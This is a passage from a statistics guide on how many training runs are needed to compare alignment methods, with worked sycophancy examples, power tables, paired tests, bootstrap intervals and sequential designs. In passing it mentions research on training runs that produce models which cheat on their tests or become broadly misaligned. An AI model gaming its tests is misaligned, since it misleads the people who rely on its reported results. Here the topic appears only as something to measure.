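With a 5% false-positive rate, the difference counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain is Δ, the measured difference varies around Δ and falls more than 0.84 standard errors below it 20% of the time. To reach 80% power, Δ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting Δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

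*n* per method = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)².

For a different error rate or power, the researcher replaces 1.96 with the *z* value for the chosen error rate and 0.84 with the *z* value for the chosen power. In the sycophancy example, σ was 4 points and the gain was 6 points, so the researcher needs seven runs per method. With one run per method, the chance of detecting the gain was 18%.

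*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. The table adds a larger and a smaller gain, and a column that corrects for small samples.

| True gain | Runs per method, formula above | Runs per method, *t* distribution |
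|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 6 |
| 5 points | 16 | 17 |
| 3 points | 44 | 45 |
| 2 points | 99 | 100 |
| 1 point | 393 | 394 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. A 2-point improvement therefore takes more than twice as many runs to establish as a 3-point one.

The correction matters most in the first row. The formula treats σ as known, while the *t* distribution allows for the uncertainty in estimating it. With four runs per method, the difference must exceed 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the power to detect a gain of two standard deviations is about 66%, not 80%. Six runs per method are enough to reach 80%. A good shortcut is to add one run per method to the formula's answer before rounding up.

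The correction also prevents the formula from giving one seed per method, which would make a *t*-test impossible because a single run of each method provides no estimate of the spread. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured how unequally it transcribed different groups of speakers. For some of their measures, the uncorrected formula gives one seed per method.

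A stricter standard costs less than one might expect. Raising the power from 80% to 90% changes 0.84 to 1.28 and adds about a third to the number of runs. Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% changes 1.96 to 2.58 and adds about half. Kirouane and Petrocheilos chose 90% power for their Greek models, which had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that their largest effect, 6.3 points, needed about 11 runs per method and a 3.2-point effect about 40, and they could afford neither. (Researchers who test many ideas need a stricter error rate, which a later section covers.)

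### The paired version

If the two methods share a base model, a seed or both, the researcher can analyse the difference within each pair. The formula then uses *s*, the standard deviation of those differences, and loses its factor of 2:

*n* pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / Δ)² ≈ 8 × (*s* / Δ)².

Krishnamachari recommends this version, with *s* estimated from a pilot of about ten seeds. (A chart in the same guide suggests that nearly 80 paired seeds are enough for a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, but the formula gives about 200.)

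Pairing does not halve the number of runs just because its formula lacks the factor of 2. If the paired scores have a correlation of *c*, then *s*² = 2σ²(1 − *c*). With no correlation, *s* is 1.41σ, and the two formulas give the same answer. A researcher who mistakenly uses σ in the paired formula will plan half as many runs as needed if the scores are uncorrelated, and five times as many as needed if the correlation is 0.9.

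With a standard deviation of 5 points and a true gain of 5, the *t* distribution gives these requirements:

| Correlation between paired scores | Standard deviation of the differences | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 points | 18 |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 points | 4 |

If the paired scores are uncorrelated, pairing requires one more run per method than the unpaired design, because *n* pairs provide only *n* differences from which to estimate the spread. The pilot therefore needs to include both methods so that it can measure the correlation, which two separate estimates of σ don't show.

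Reveron-Fonseca used the paired formula to compare game-playing agents with and without memory, and calculated that detecting a 20-point gap needed 3 paired seeds and a 10-point gap needed 11. The figure of 3 is too low because it lacks the small-sample correction. The standard deviation of the differences was roughly 11.6 points, so three pairs would detect a 20-point gap only about 38% of the time, and 80% power requires five pairs.

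### Choosing the target gain

The target improvement used to calculate the number of runs should be the smallest one that would change a decision. If a new method makes training more expensive, a developer might adopt it for a 3-point fall in sycophancy but not for a 1-point fall. The target is then 3 points, regardless of the improvement the researcher hopes to find.

Some researchers instead use the gain seen in a pilot. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) did this in the worked example in *How Many Random Seeds?*, an early guide to power analysis for reinforcement learning. They trained two variants of an algorithm to control a simulated running robot, with five runs each. The average rewards differed by 1,382, which was not significant (*p* = 0.1). They calculated that they would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time with five runs per variant and 19% with ten. They then used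 ten runs per variant and found a significant difference of 1,633.

The plan worked because the second estimate was at least as large as the first, but it could easily have failed. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn that early results that look interesting are usually overestimates, since researchers tend to follow up the lucky ones. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the consequence in medicine. A small trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, so the researchers plan a second trial with 500 patients. The true reduction is 8%, which a trial of that size is too small to detect, so the second trial finds no effect and people wrongly conclude that the first result failed to replicate.

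Gelman and Carlin point out that a target based on importance can also be too optimistic, because the true effect may be smaller than hoped. If a researcher plans for 80% power at a 6-point gain and the true gain is 3 points, the power drops to 29%. A non-significant result from such a study is some evidence against a 6-point gain but very little against a 3-point one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend calculating the power for several possible gains before starting, since the true gain is the hardest input to estimate.

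### How little a three-run pilot tells

The standard deviation is also uncertain because it is estimated from experiments. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation after three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so its range is even wider.

If a pilot gives a standard deviation of 5 points and the researcher wants to detect a 5-point gain, the formula gives 16 runs per method. The last column shows how many runs the researcher would need if the true standard deviation were at either end of its interval.

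| Runs in the pilot | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 to 31 points | 5 to 620 |
| 5 | 3.0 to 14 points | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 3.4 to 9.1 points | 8 to 53 |
| 20 | 3.8 to 7.3 points | 10 to 34 |

A three-run pilot can reveal that a planned comparison is hopeless, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how many runs the comparison needs.

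Researchers who rely on a small pilot tend to plan too few runs. Colas and colleagues show that a standard deviation estimated from five runs is on average 6% too low, and that an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In their example, a researcher whose estimate was 40% too low would plan 7 runs per method when 17 are needed. With the one-sided test in their paper, 7 runs would detect the effect slightly less than half the time. They advise at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation suggests.

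Few alignment researchers can afford 20 pilot runs, but many already have small sets of repeated runs from related experiments. They can pool these by averaging the sets' variances, weighting each by its set's number of runs minus one. Five sets of three runs give about as much information as a single pilot of 11 runs, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is then 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The sets can have different average scores because each variance measures only the spread within its own set.

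Pooled settings need to have similar spreads, which is a serious restriction. When Ginjala and colleagues doubled their training data and made it more varied, the number of seeds they needed to detect a given change in one fairness measure fell from five to one. They conclude that researchers should measure the spread in each setting rather than borrow it from another. Pooling across small variations of one recipe is reasonable if the base model, the test and the amount of data stay the same. Pooling a stable task with an unstable one would give a figure that is wrong for both.

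A researcher can also plan for a standard deviation higher than the estimate, such as the upper limit of a one-sided 80% interval. The true standard deviation exceeds this limit in only one pilot in five. For a ten-run pilot, the limit is 1.29 times the estimate, which raises the requirement in the example from 16 runs per arm to 27. For a three-run pilot, it is 2.1 times the estimate, which raises the requirement to 71. If both pilots gave the same estimate, the seven extra pilot runs would therefore reduce the main experiment by 44 runs per arm.

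The pilot must measure variation between runs. Verma warns against substituting the spread between checkpoints of a single run or the sampling error of the test. The pilot must also use the same test as the main comparison, because the variation can depend on the test. The word error rates of the six speech models that Ginjala and colleagues trained differed by at most 0.04 points on recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection. Similarly, refusal rates can vary between runs even when scores on ordinary tasks are steady.

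Reducing the variation between runs sometimes takes less compute than adding runs. Verma reports that one training set-up, which stored the weights in a 4-bit format, had a standard deviation about a third that of the usual 16-bit set-up. This cut the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to 6 or 7. Researchers should check that such a difference is not due to chance before relying on it. If two set-ups have the same true standard deviation and each is run three times, one measured standard deviation will still be at least three times the other a fifth of the time.

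### When a run either fails or doesn't

Some claims are about how often training goes wrong, such as what share of runs produce a model that cheats on its tests or becomes broadly misaligned. For these claims, each run gives only a yes-or-no result.

If the two methods' failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the variances of single runs are *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). The number of runs per method for 80% power is roughly

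7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Showing that a method cuts the failure rate from 30% to 10% takes about 60 runs per method. Showing a cut from 20% to 10% takes about 200, and from 10% to 1% about 100. With three runs per method, no outcome can be significant at the 5% level. Even if all three runs of the old method fail and all three runs of the new method succeed, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives *p* = 0.10. With five runs per method, the result is significant if four of the old method's runs fail and none of the new method's do.

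Turning a continuous score into a yes/no verdict wastes information. For the game-playing agents, detecting a 10-point gap took 11 paired seeds with the success rate but 93 with the verdict. If a model's rate of harmful answers is available, researchers should compare the rates and use the verdict only when the claim is about failures themselves.

Continuous scores that fall into two clusters behave much like pass/fail verdicts. If successful runs score 80% and failed runs score 40%, a new method that cuts failures from 30% to 10% raises the average by 8 points. Detecting that improvement still takes about 60 runs per method, because nearly all the variation comes from whether a run failed.

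For distributions like this, the formula is only a rough guide, and Card and colleagues describe a more flexible method. The researcher writes a short program that generates scores under stated assumptions, for example that one run in ten fails and the rest vary by 2 points. The program simulates thousands of experiments with a chosen number of runs and applies the planned statistical test to each. The share that detect the improvement is the power. If it is too low, the researcher increases the number of runs and tries again. The simulation takes minutes on a laptop, and repeating it with different failure rates shows how much the required number of runs depends on that assumption.

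### No failures in *n* runs

A researcher may see no bad runs at all and want to know how common they could still be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
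| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three runs without a failure are compatible with a method that fails more often than it works. For larger numbers of runs, 3/*n* closely approximates the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when none of the *n* runs fails. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In an earlier example, method B usually made models safer but produced a very harmful one in one run out of ten. A researcher would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful model. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate, so a researcher who sees one would need 46 runs in total, with no other failures, to show that the rate is below 10%.

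The bound applies to whatever the researcher sampled independently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the rule of three on 1,000 reasoning texts from the original model, before fine-tuning. None were in Greek, so they concluded that at most 0.3% of that model's texts would be. A thousand harmless answers from one fine-tuned model would similarly bound that model's rate of harmful answers, but they count as only one training run. With one clean run, the upper bound on the share of bad runs is 95%.

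The calculation also assumes that the test detects every bad model. If it detects only half of them, 29 clean results show that fewer than 10% of runs are detectably bad, so up to 20% could be bad.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A study with low power will usually miss a real improvement. When it does detect one, it tends to overstate the size, because the measured gain must exceed the significance threshold. If that threshold is larger than the true gain, only an overestimate can exceed it.

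In the sycophancy example with one run per method, the true gain was 6 points, but the measured gap had to exceed 11 points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction would therefore be at least 1.8 times the true gain, and the average significant gap would be about 14 points. If a journal published only significant results, its papers would consistently report an improvement much larger than the true one.

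Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, so exaggeration is a small problem for a well-planned study. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) shows that the ratio rises to about 1.4 at 50% power. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median medical trial in its sample had 13% power, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.9. At very low power, even the direction of a significant result becomes unreliable. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of nearly 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter (*p* = 0.015). Known influences on the sex of babies are mostly around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would be about eight times too large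 on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

The same problem affects comparisons between finished language models. In an example from Card and colleagues, one model is truly 2 points better than another, and the two get the same result on 90% of test questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the gain 1.9-fold. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80%, and they overstate it 1.1-fold. Card and colleagues also found that, among papers claiming record scores on the GLUE collection, the average claimed gain on the paraphrase test MRPC was 0.63 points, while a comparison needed a gain of about 1.62 points for 80% power. They studied only the noise from a limited number of questions, because too few papers had reported variation between training runs. Including that variation would have lowered the power further.

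Readers can check whether a significant result may be exaggerated by calculating the study's power to detect a plausible gain. The estimate of that gain has to come from outside the study, for example from larger experiments on similar methods. Power calculated from the observed gain is just the *p*-value in another form, so a result that just reaches *p* = 0.05 will always appear to have had about 50% power.

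### Three seeds and five seeds

The custom of reporting three or five seeds in machine learning did not come from a power analysis. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) noted that papers often averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best of several. The paper also split ten runs of one algorithm, differing only in seed, into two groups of five, and the groups' learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A year later, Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and found a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.031).

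The main problem with using few seeds is that real improvements go unnoticed. False positives are a smaller problem because a *t*-test requires a larger difference when samples are small. Colas and colleagues found that its false-positive rate with five runs was only slightly above the intended 5%.

The next table shows the smallest true gain that a *t*-test detects with 80% power at each number of runs per method.

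| Run-to-run standard deviation | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 1 point | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 2 points | 6.1 points | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 4 points | 12.3 points | 8.1 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 points | 30.7 points | 20.2 points | 13.2 points |

Three runs per method, each with a different seed, can detect a gain of about three standard deviations, and five can detect a gain of about two. The most stable reinforcement learning runs described earlier have a standard deviation near half a point, so three runs are enough to detect a 1.5-point gain. Refusal rates vary by roughly 2 to 4 points between runs on one base model, so three runs can reliably detect only changes of 6 to 12 points. That is enough to show that a method removes most of a model's refusals, but not that one safety recipe is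 a few points better than another. In the sycophancy example, three runs per method would detect the 6-point gain 29% of the time, and five would detect it 55% of the time. Reaching 80% takes nine runs per method, two more than the uncorrected formula gives.

Pairing helps little with only three seeds. With three differences, the average difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant, and the true gain must be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the differences for 80% power. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5 and σ is 4 points, the smallest gain that three pairs can detect with this power is 13 points, slightly larger than for three unpaired runs of each method. With five pairs it is 6.7 points, compared with 8.1 points for five unpaired runs of each method.

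Going from three seeds to five is therefore worthwhile. Two more runs of each method cut the smallest detectable gain by a third without pairing and by almost half with pairing. Further runs help less, and halving the smallest detectable gain at five seeds takes about 17 runs per method in total.

Sometimes the calculation calls for more runs than is practical. Ginjala and colleagues calculated that they would need 94 seeds for one measure of how unequally their speech model treated different accents, which they describe as "more than anyone will train". Their estimate came from six runs, so the true requirement could be from about 30 to 500, but the decision is the same across that range. Researchers in this position can look for a less variable measure or settle for detecting a larger change.

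## Running and analysing the comparison

A power calculation assumes that researchers will train the planned number of models and analyse them as planned. If they choose the score, the statistical test or the runs to include after seeing the results, they are more likely to mistake a chance difference for an improvement. They can make most of these choices before training starts.

### Writing the plan

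In the sycophancy example, the plan's hypothesis is that method B gives a lower sycophancy rate than method A. The main score is the share of sycophantic answers to 1,000 fixed prompts, labelled by a named judge and measured at the end of training. The researcher will train one pair of models on each of six base models, with seeds listed in advance. They will compare the pairs with a paired *t*-test and stop after six pairs whatever the result.

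The plan has to specify which checkpoint will be scored. In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) scored image classifiers by their best test accuracy over 200 passes through the data. Like taking the best of several elicitation attempts, this inflates every method's score, especially that of the method whose accuracy fluctuates most.

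### Equal tuning, then new seeds

Most methods have settings to tune, such as the learning rate, and researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines they compare it with. For a fair comparison, they should give every method the same number of tuning runs and not use the final test data for tuning. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) gave each baseline a fixed grid of settings, chose among them using only the training images, and tested on the held-out images once.

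The winning settings usually win partly because of lucky seeds, so the final comparison needs new seeds. Mao and colleagues chose the learning rate for their random-reward experiments from an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs on three seeds. They then ran a 55-run study on five other seeds and kept every completed run, including one that scored poorly. The number of answers sampled per prompt had made almost no difference in the sweep but mattered more in the new runs, so they limited that finding to the conditions they had tested.

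Testing on new seeds removes the bias that comes from developing a method on the seeds used to test it, but the result can still be imprecise if the experiment is small. *CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) developed a controller for simulated physical systems on seeds 0 to 82 and reported results only for seeds 83 to 92, including all failures. In a pole-balancing task with altered physics, the controller led its closest rival by 12 points, with a 95% interval from 77 points behind to 101 ahead. New seeds also can't correct for settings tuned to the test prompts, so the final comparison needs new prompts too.

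### Pairs and failed runs

Both models in a pair should share a base model, a seed and a set of test prompts. In their audit of self-training, Xu and colleagues first scored one seed on a full set of problems and the other two on a sample of 175, so a difference between seeds could have come from the problems. They then rescored the first seed on the same 175 problems, using the answers they already had. Majority-vote training still helped with that seed and did harm with the other two.

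Using the same seed for both methods may achieve little. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes that two runs with the same seed still differ if their training images differ. Likewise, if method B adds examples to the training data, the same seed shuffles a different list of examples, so the paired scores may barely correlate.

A run that collapses or produces a worse model is a result and stays in the analysis. If a run stops because a machine lost power, researchers can repeat it with the same seed. They should write this rule into the plan in advance and apply it to both methods.

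### Six pairs, from raw scores to an interval

Suppose the researcher follows the plan and gets these sycophancy rates:

| Base model | Method A | Method B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 24% | 7 points |
| 2 | 26% | 23% | 3 points |
| 3 | 36% | 27% | 9 points |
| 4 | 33% | 29% | 4 points |
| 5 | 25% | 26% | −1 point |
| 6 | 29% | 21% | 8 points |

Each run contributes one number, as Krishnamachari recommends, and each pair contributes one difference. The average reduction is 5 points. The six reductions deviate from that average by 2, −2, 4, −1, −6 and 3 points, and the squares of these deviations add up to 70. Dividing by 5 gives a variance of 14, so the standard deviation is about 3.7 points and the standard error is 3.7/√6 ≈ 1.5 points.

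With six pairs, the 95% interval from the *t* distribution extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the average. That gives 5 ± 3.9, or 1.1 to 8.9 points, and the p-value is 0.022. Method B probably reduces sycophancy, but a developer who would adopt it only for a reduction of at least 3 points can't yet be sure the reduction is that large.

If the researcher dropped the fifth pair because its training "looked unstable", the result would look much stronger. The average reduction would rise to 6.2 points and the p-value would fall to 0.006.

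The interval reflects only what varied between pairs. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. It used five fine-tuning seeds per condition and calculated *t* intervals across them. But it generated the training data for each trait only once, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change with new data.

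### Which test to use

Other standard analyses of the same six pairs give noticeably different answers:

| Analysis | p-value | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Paired *t*-test | 0.022 | 1.1 to 8.9 points |
| Welch's *t*-test | 0.040 | 0.3 to 9.7 points |
| Sign-flip permutation test | 0.063 | −1 to 9 points |
| Sign test | 0.22 | −1 to 9 points |

Welch's *t*-test compares the two groups' averages without using the pairs and allows the groups to have different spreads. It suits runs that share neither a base model nor a seed. In this example, it does not account for the correlation of 0.49 between the paired scores, so its interval is wider than necessary.

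A permutation test compares the result with the results that relabelling the data would produce. If the methods are equally good, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs, and four of these give an average at least 5 points from zero, so the p-value is 4/64. For unpaired runs, the researcher shuffles the method labels instead.

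This test doesn't assume a bell curve, which makes it useful for oddly shaped scores when there are plenty of runs. However, Mao and colleagues note that it is valid only if the paired differences are symmetric around zero when there is no effect, which is a stricter condition than equal averages. A method that usually helps a little and occasionally fails badly can break the symmetry condition.

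The sign test counts how many pairs favour each method, without using the size of the differences. It is reasonable when the sizes mean little, for example when a judge only picks the better of two models.

For continuous scores without obvious clusters or extreme failures, a *t*-test is usually the best choice when there are few runs. The paired version suits paired runs, and Welch's version suits independent ones. The researcher has to choose the test in advance, because anyone who runs four tests and reports the smallest p-value has four chances of a false positive.

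### The smallest possible p-value

Exact tests count arrangements of the data, so with few runs they can't produce a small p-value. The differences from three pairs of runs have eight possible combinations of signs, so even if all three favour the new method, the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. With three unpaired runs of each method, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

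| Runs per method | Smallest p-value with pairs | Smallest p-value without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least six pairs, and with only six, all must favour the same method. The fifth pair in the example does not, so the result cannot be significant at that level, however large the other five differences are.

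A sign test on three seeds may not distinguish a clear effect from an uncertain one, as Shoeb and colleagues' results show. Their method skipped 53.6 percentage points more of the weight-update calculations than ordinary training did, with a 95% interval of 52.9 to 54.3. Accuracy was 0.18 points lower, with an interval from a loss of 0.59 to a gain of 0.23. The sign test gave *p* = 0.25 for both differences, although the saving is beyond doubt and the method may not reduce accuracy at all.

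*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) recommends claiming an improvement only if a permutation test on paired runs gives *p* < 0.05 and a confidence interval lies above zero. Du tried this rule with three seeds on six changes to small image and text classifiers, and none passed. With three seeds, the rule would reject an improvement of any size, though Du presents the result as useful caution.

Welch's test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for two of these changes. Du considers these p-values too optimistic, but the experiment can't establish that. In its "no improvement" cases, the same model was trained twice with the same seed, so the difference was exactly zero and couldn't show how often either test produces false positives.

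Researchers with few runs can still use a permutation test as supporting evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets a minimum effect size in advance and relies mainly on that threshold when few rearrangements are possible.

### Counting prompts as if they were runs

Now suppose the researcher ignores which run each answer came from and pools them all. Six models answering 1,000 prompts each give 6,000 answers per method, of which 30% are sycophantic for method A and 25% for method B. The usual formula for independent answers gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference, an interval of 3.4 to 6.6 points and a p-value of about 0.0000000008. This p-value is roughly 27 million times smaller than the one from the paired *t*-test on the same data.

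The mistake matters even if answers from the same model are barely correlated. The design effect, a formula from survey statistics quoted in *GYROval* (2026), gives the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + correlation within a group × (group size − 1).

In the earlier example, differences between runs contributed 16 of the total variance of 2,100, so two answers from the same run have a correlation of only 0.008. With 1,000 answers per run, the design effect is still 8.6, so those answers give as much information about the method as 116 independent ones. Even unlimited answers from one run would be equivalent to only about 131 independent ones.

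Responses can also be correlated when several models answer the same prompt, and treating them as independent makes intervals too narrow. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the effective sample was about 1,716 and the published intervals were 2.3 times too narrow. The audit's main effects were large enough to hold after the correction, but smaller effects often aren't. In *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a comparison of training objectives for classifiers, a difference was significant when the analysis counted 90 pairs as independent, but not when it grouped readings of the same run and condition.

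### Resampling runs before prompts

Some scores, such as a ratio of two rates or a median over several tests, have no simple formula for the standard error. For these, a bootstrap resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the score thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. A hierarchical bootstrap draws whole runs first and then prompts, so that the interval reflects variation in both. If every model answered the same prompts, each resample should use the same draw of prompts for all the runs.

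Leaving a level of variation out of the bootstrap can make the interval far too narrow. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate computers. When the bootstrap resampled only repeated attempts at the same tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the task configurations raised this to 56%, and adding the scenarios raised it to 95%.

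Variation between training runs is one of the sources of uncertainty that researchers leave out when they compute intervals. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, intervals from resampling only images were typically half as wide as those from resampling both images and seeds. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which trained models on long-term records of individuals and households, estimated an effect of 0.0037. Averaging over the five seeds gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075, but resampling the seeds gave −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, so the paper reported no effect.

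An interval that accounts for only some sources of variation is acceptable if it is labelled with the ones it includes. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states that its intervals reflect the choice of problems but not the training seeds, and it reports each seed's result separately.

The bootstrap can't make up for having too few runs. Three paired differences have 27 equally likely resamples, and one of them contains the smallest difference three times. Since 1/27 is more than 2.5%, the ordinary 95% interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. It excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which happens 25% of the time if the method has no effect. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, which had four runs per setting, therefore treats its bootstrap intervals as descriptions of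 those runs and not as tests.

Alternatively, a hierarchical statistical model estimates the variation between base models, runs and prompts together, and works well when some base models have more runs than others. But with only two or three base models, its estimate of how much they differ depends heavily on the researcher's assumptions. For a balanced experiment with one main score, a *t*-test on the run averages is simpler and usually just as good.

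### Showing that capability was not harmed

Researchers who claim that an alignment method works usually also claim that it doesn't make models less capable. They often support this by reporting no significant difference on capability tests. But a small, noisy experiment will rarely find a significant difference even when one exists, so weaker experiments are more likely to appear to support the claim.

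A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the method preserved capability. The researcher sets the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, beforehand and claims that capability was preserved only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

Suppose method B changed accuracy on a general-knowledge test by −1, 0.5, −2, 0, 0.5 and −1 points in the six pairs. The average change is −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 0.5. Method B passes with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 1, although the change is not significant. The researcher can plan for the stricter margin by using the formula for paired runs with the margin in place of the gain. If method B truly causes no loss and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, about ten pairs give 80% power.

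Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, applied such a test to image generators trained with five seeds per method. They tested whether an outside judge could score only 1 in 64 training images without much loss compared with scoring them all. They set the margin at half the benefit of full judging, or 5.55 points on the main benchmark. One method scored 2.5 points lower than full judging and passed, because its interval ruled out a loss of more than 4.3 points. A simpler method scored 5.9 points lower and failed.

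A method called "non-inferior" can therefore still be several points worse. Chen and Pan allowed a loss of up to half the benefit, and they also report that the first method would have failed if the limit had been below about 40%. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can often pick one that passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on language models' internal activity, adopted a 7-point margin after its results were known, and it properly labels that analysis exploratory.

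In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop methods against ten kinds of alignment failure. The study's capability check put the burden of proof on showing harm, since the researchers rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's. The tests used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows instructions exactly.

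At a score of 70% on 200 questions, the confidence interval extends 6.4 points in each direction. Two such intervals stop overlapping only if the score falls by almost 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the actual tolerance at roughly 11 to 13 points. An ordinary significance test of the difference would have detected a drop of about 9 points. With only 50 questions, even a drop of about 25 points could have passed the check.

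The selected methods reduced some capabilities. General knowledge held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases, but instruction-following fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop passed the check on its own. If the changes were only test noise and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The results were not fully independent, because the ten cases used five original models and the same prompts, but the consistent direction is still good evidence of a real loss.

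Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The check is a sensible filter for searching through hundreds of candidates, because it runs in minutes and removes badly damaged models. To show that one finished model had lost no more than 5 points, they would have needed about 1,300 prompts for each of the two models, or fewer if they paired the answers by prompt. A claim about the method would also require several training runs.

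### Adding runs until the result is significant

If the six pairs had given *p* = 0.08, training two more pairs at a time and retesting until the p-value fell below 0.05 would make a false positive more likely, because each new test is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. When the methods are equally good and the spread is known, testing after each of five equal batches of runs gives a false positive 14% of the time, and testing after each of ten gives one 19% of the time. A researcher who kept adding batches without limit would eventually get a significant result.

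A group sequential design allows early stopping by making each test stricter. With two planned tests, for example after six and twelve pairs, a threshold of 2.9% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. The paired result of *p* = 0.022 would justify stopping after six pairs. Another version uses 0.5% for the first test and 4.8% for the second. With the same result, it would require running the other six pairs, but it loses almost no power if the experiment runs to the end. Both versions save runs when the effect is large, although the thresholds are only approximate with so few pairs.

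Training runs often finish one at a time, and a likelihood ratio lets the researcher check after every pair. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, for example a true reduction of 6 points and no reduction. If the paired differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the ratio after *n* pairs is

exp((6 × total reduction − 18*n*) / *s*²).

If there is no true reduction, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the researcher checks it. With *s* = 4, it reaches about 43 after the third pair in the example, so the researcher could stop there. However, *s* has to come from earlier runs, which is a weakness because the result depends on it. With *s* = 5.7, the ratio never exceeds 10 over the six pairs.

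Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a statement of how plausible different effects were beforehand. Suppose the researcher expected the true reduction to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Weighting the prior and the data by the inverse of their variances gives an estimate of

(5 / 2.33) / (1 / 2.33 + 1 / 9) ≈ 4.0 points,

where 2.33 is the squared standard error. The 95% range is 1.3 to 6.6 points, and the probability that the reduction exceeds 3 points is 76%. (These figures treat the standard error as known, so they are slightly too confident.) This helps a developer decide more directly than a p-value does, and the prior pulls down estimates that look too good.

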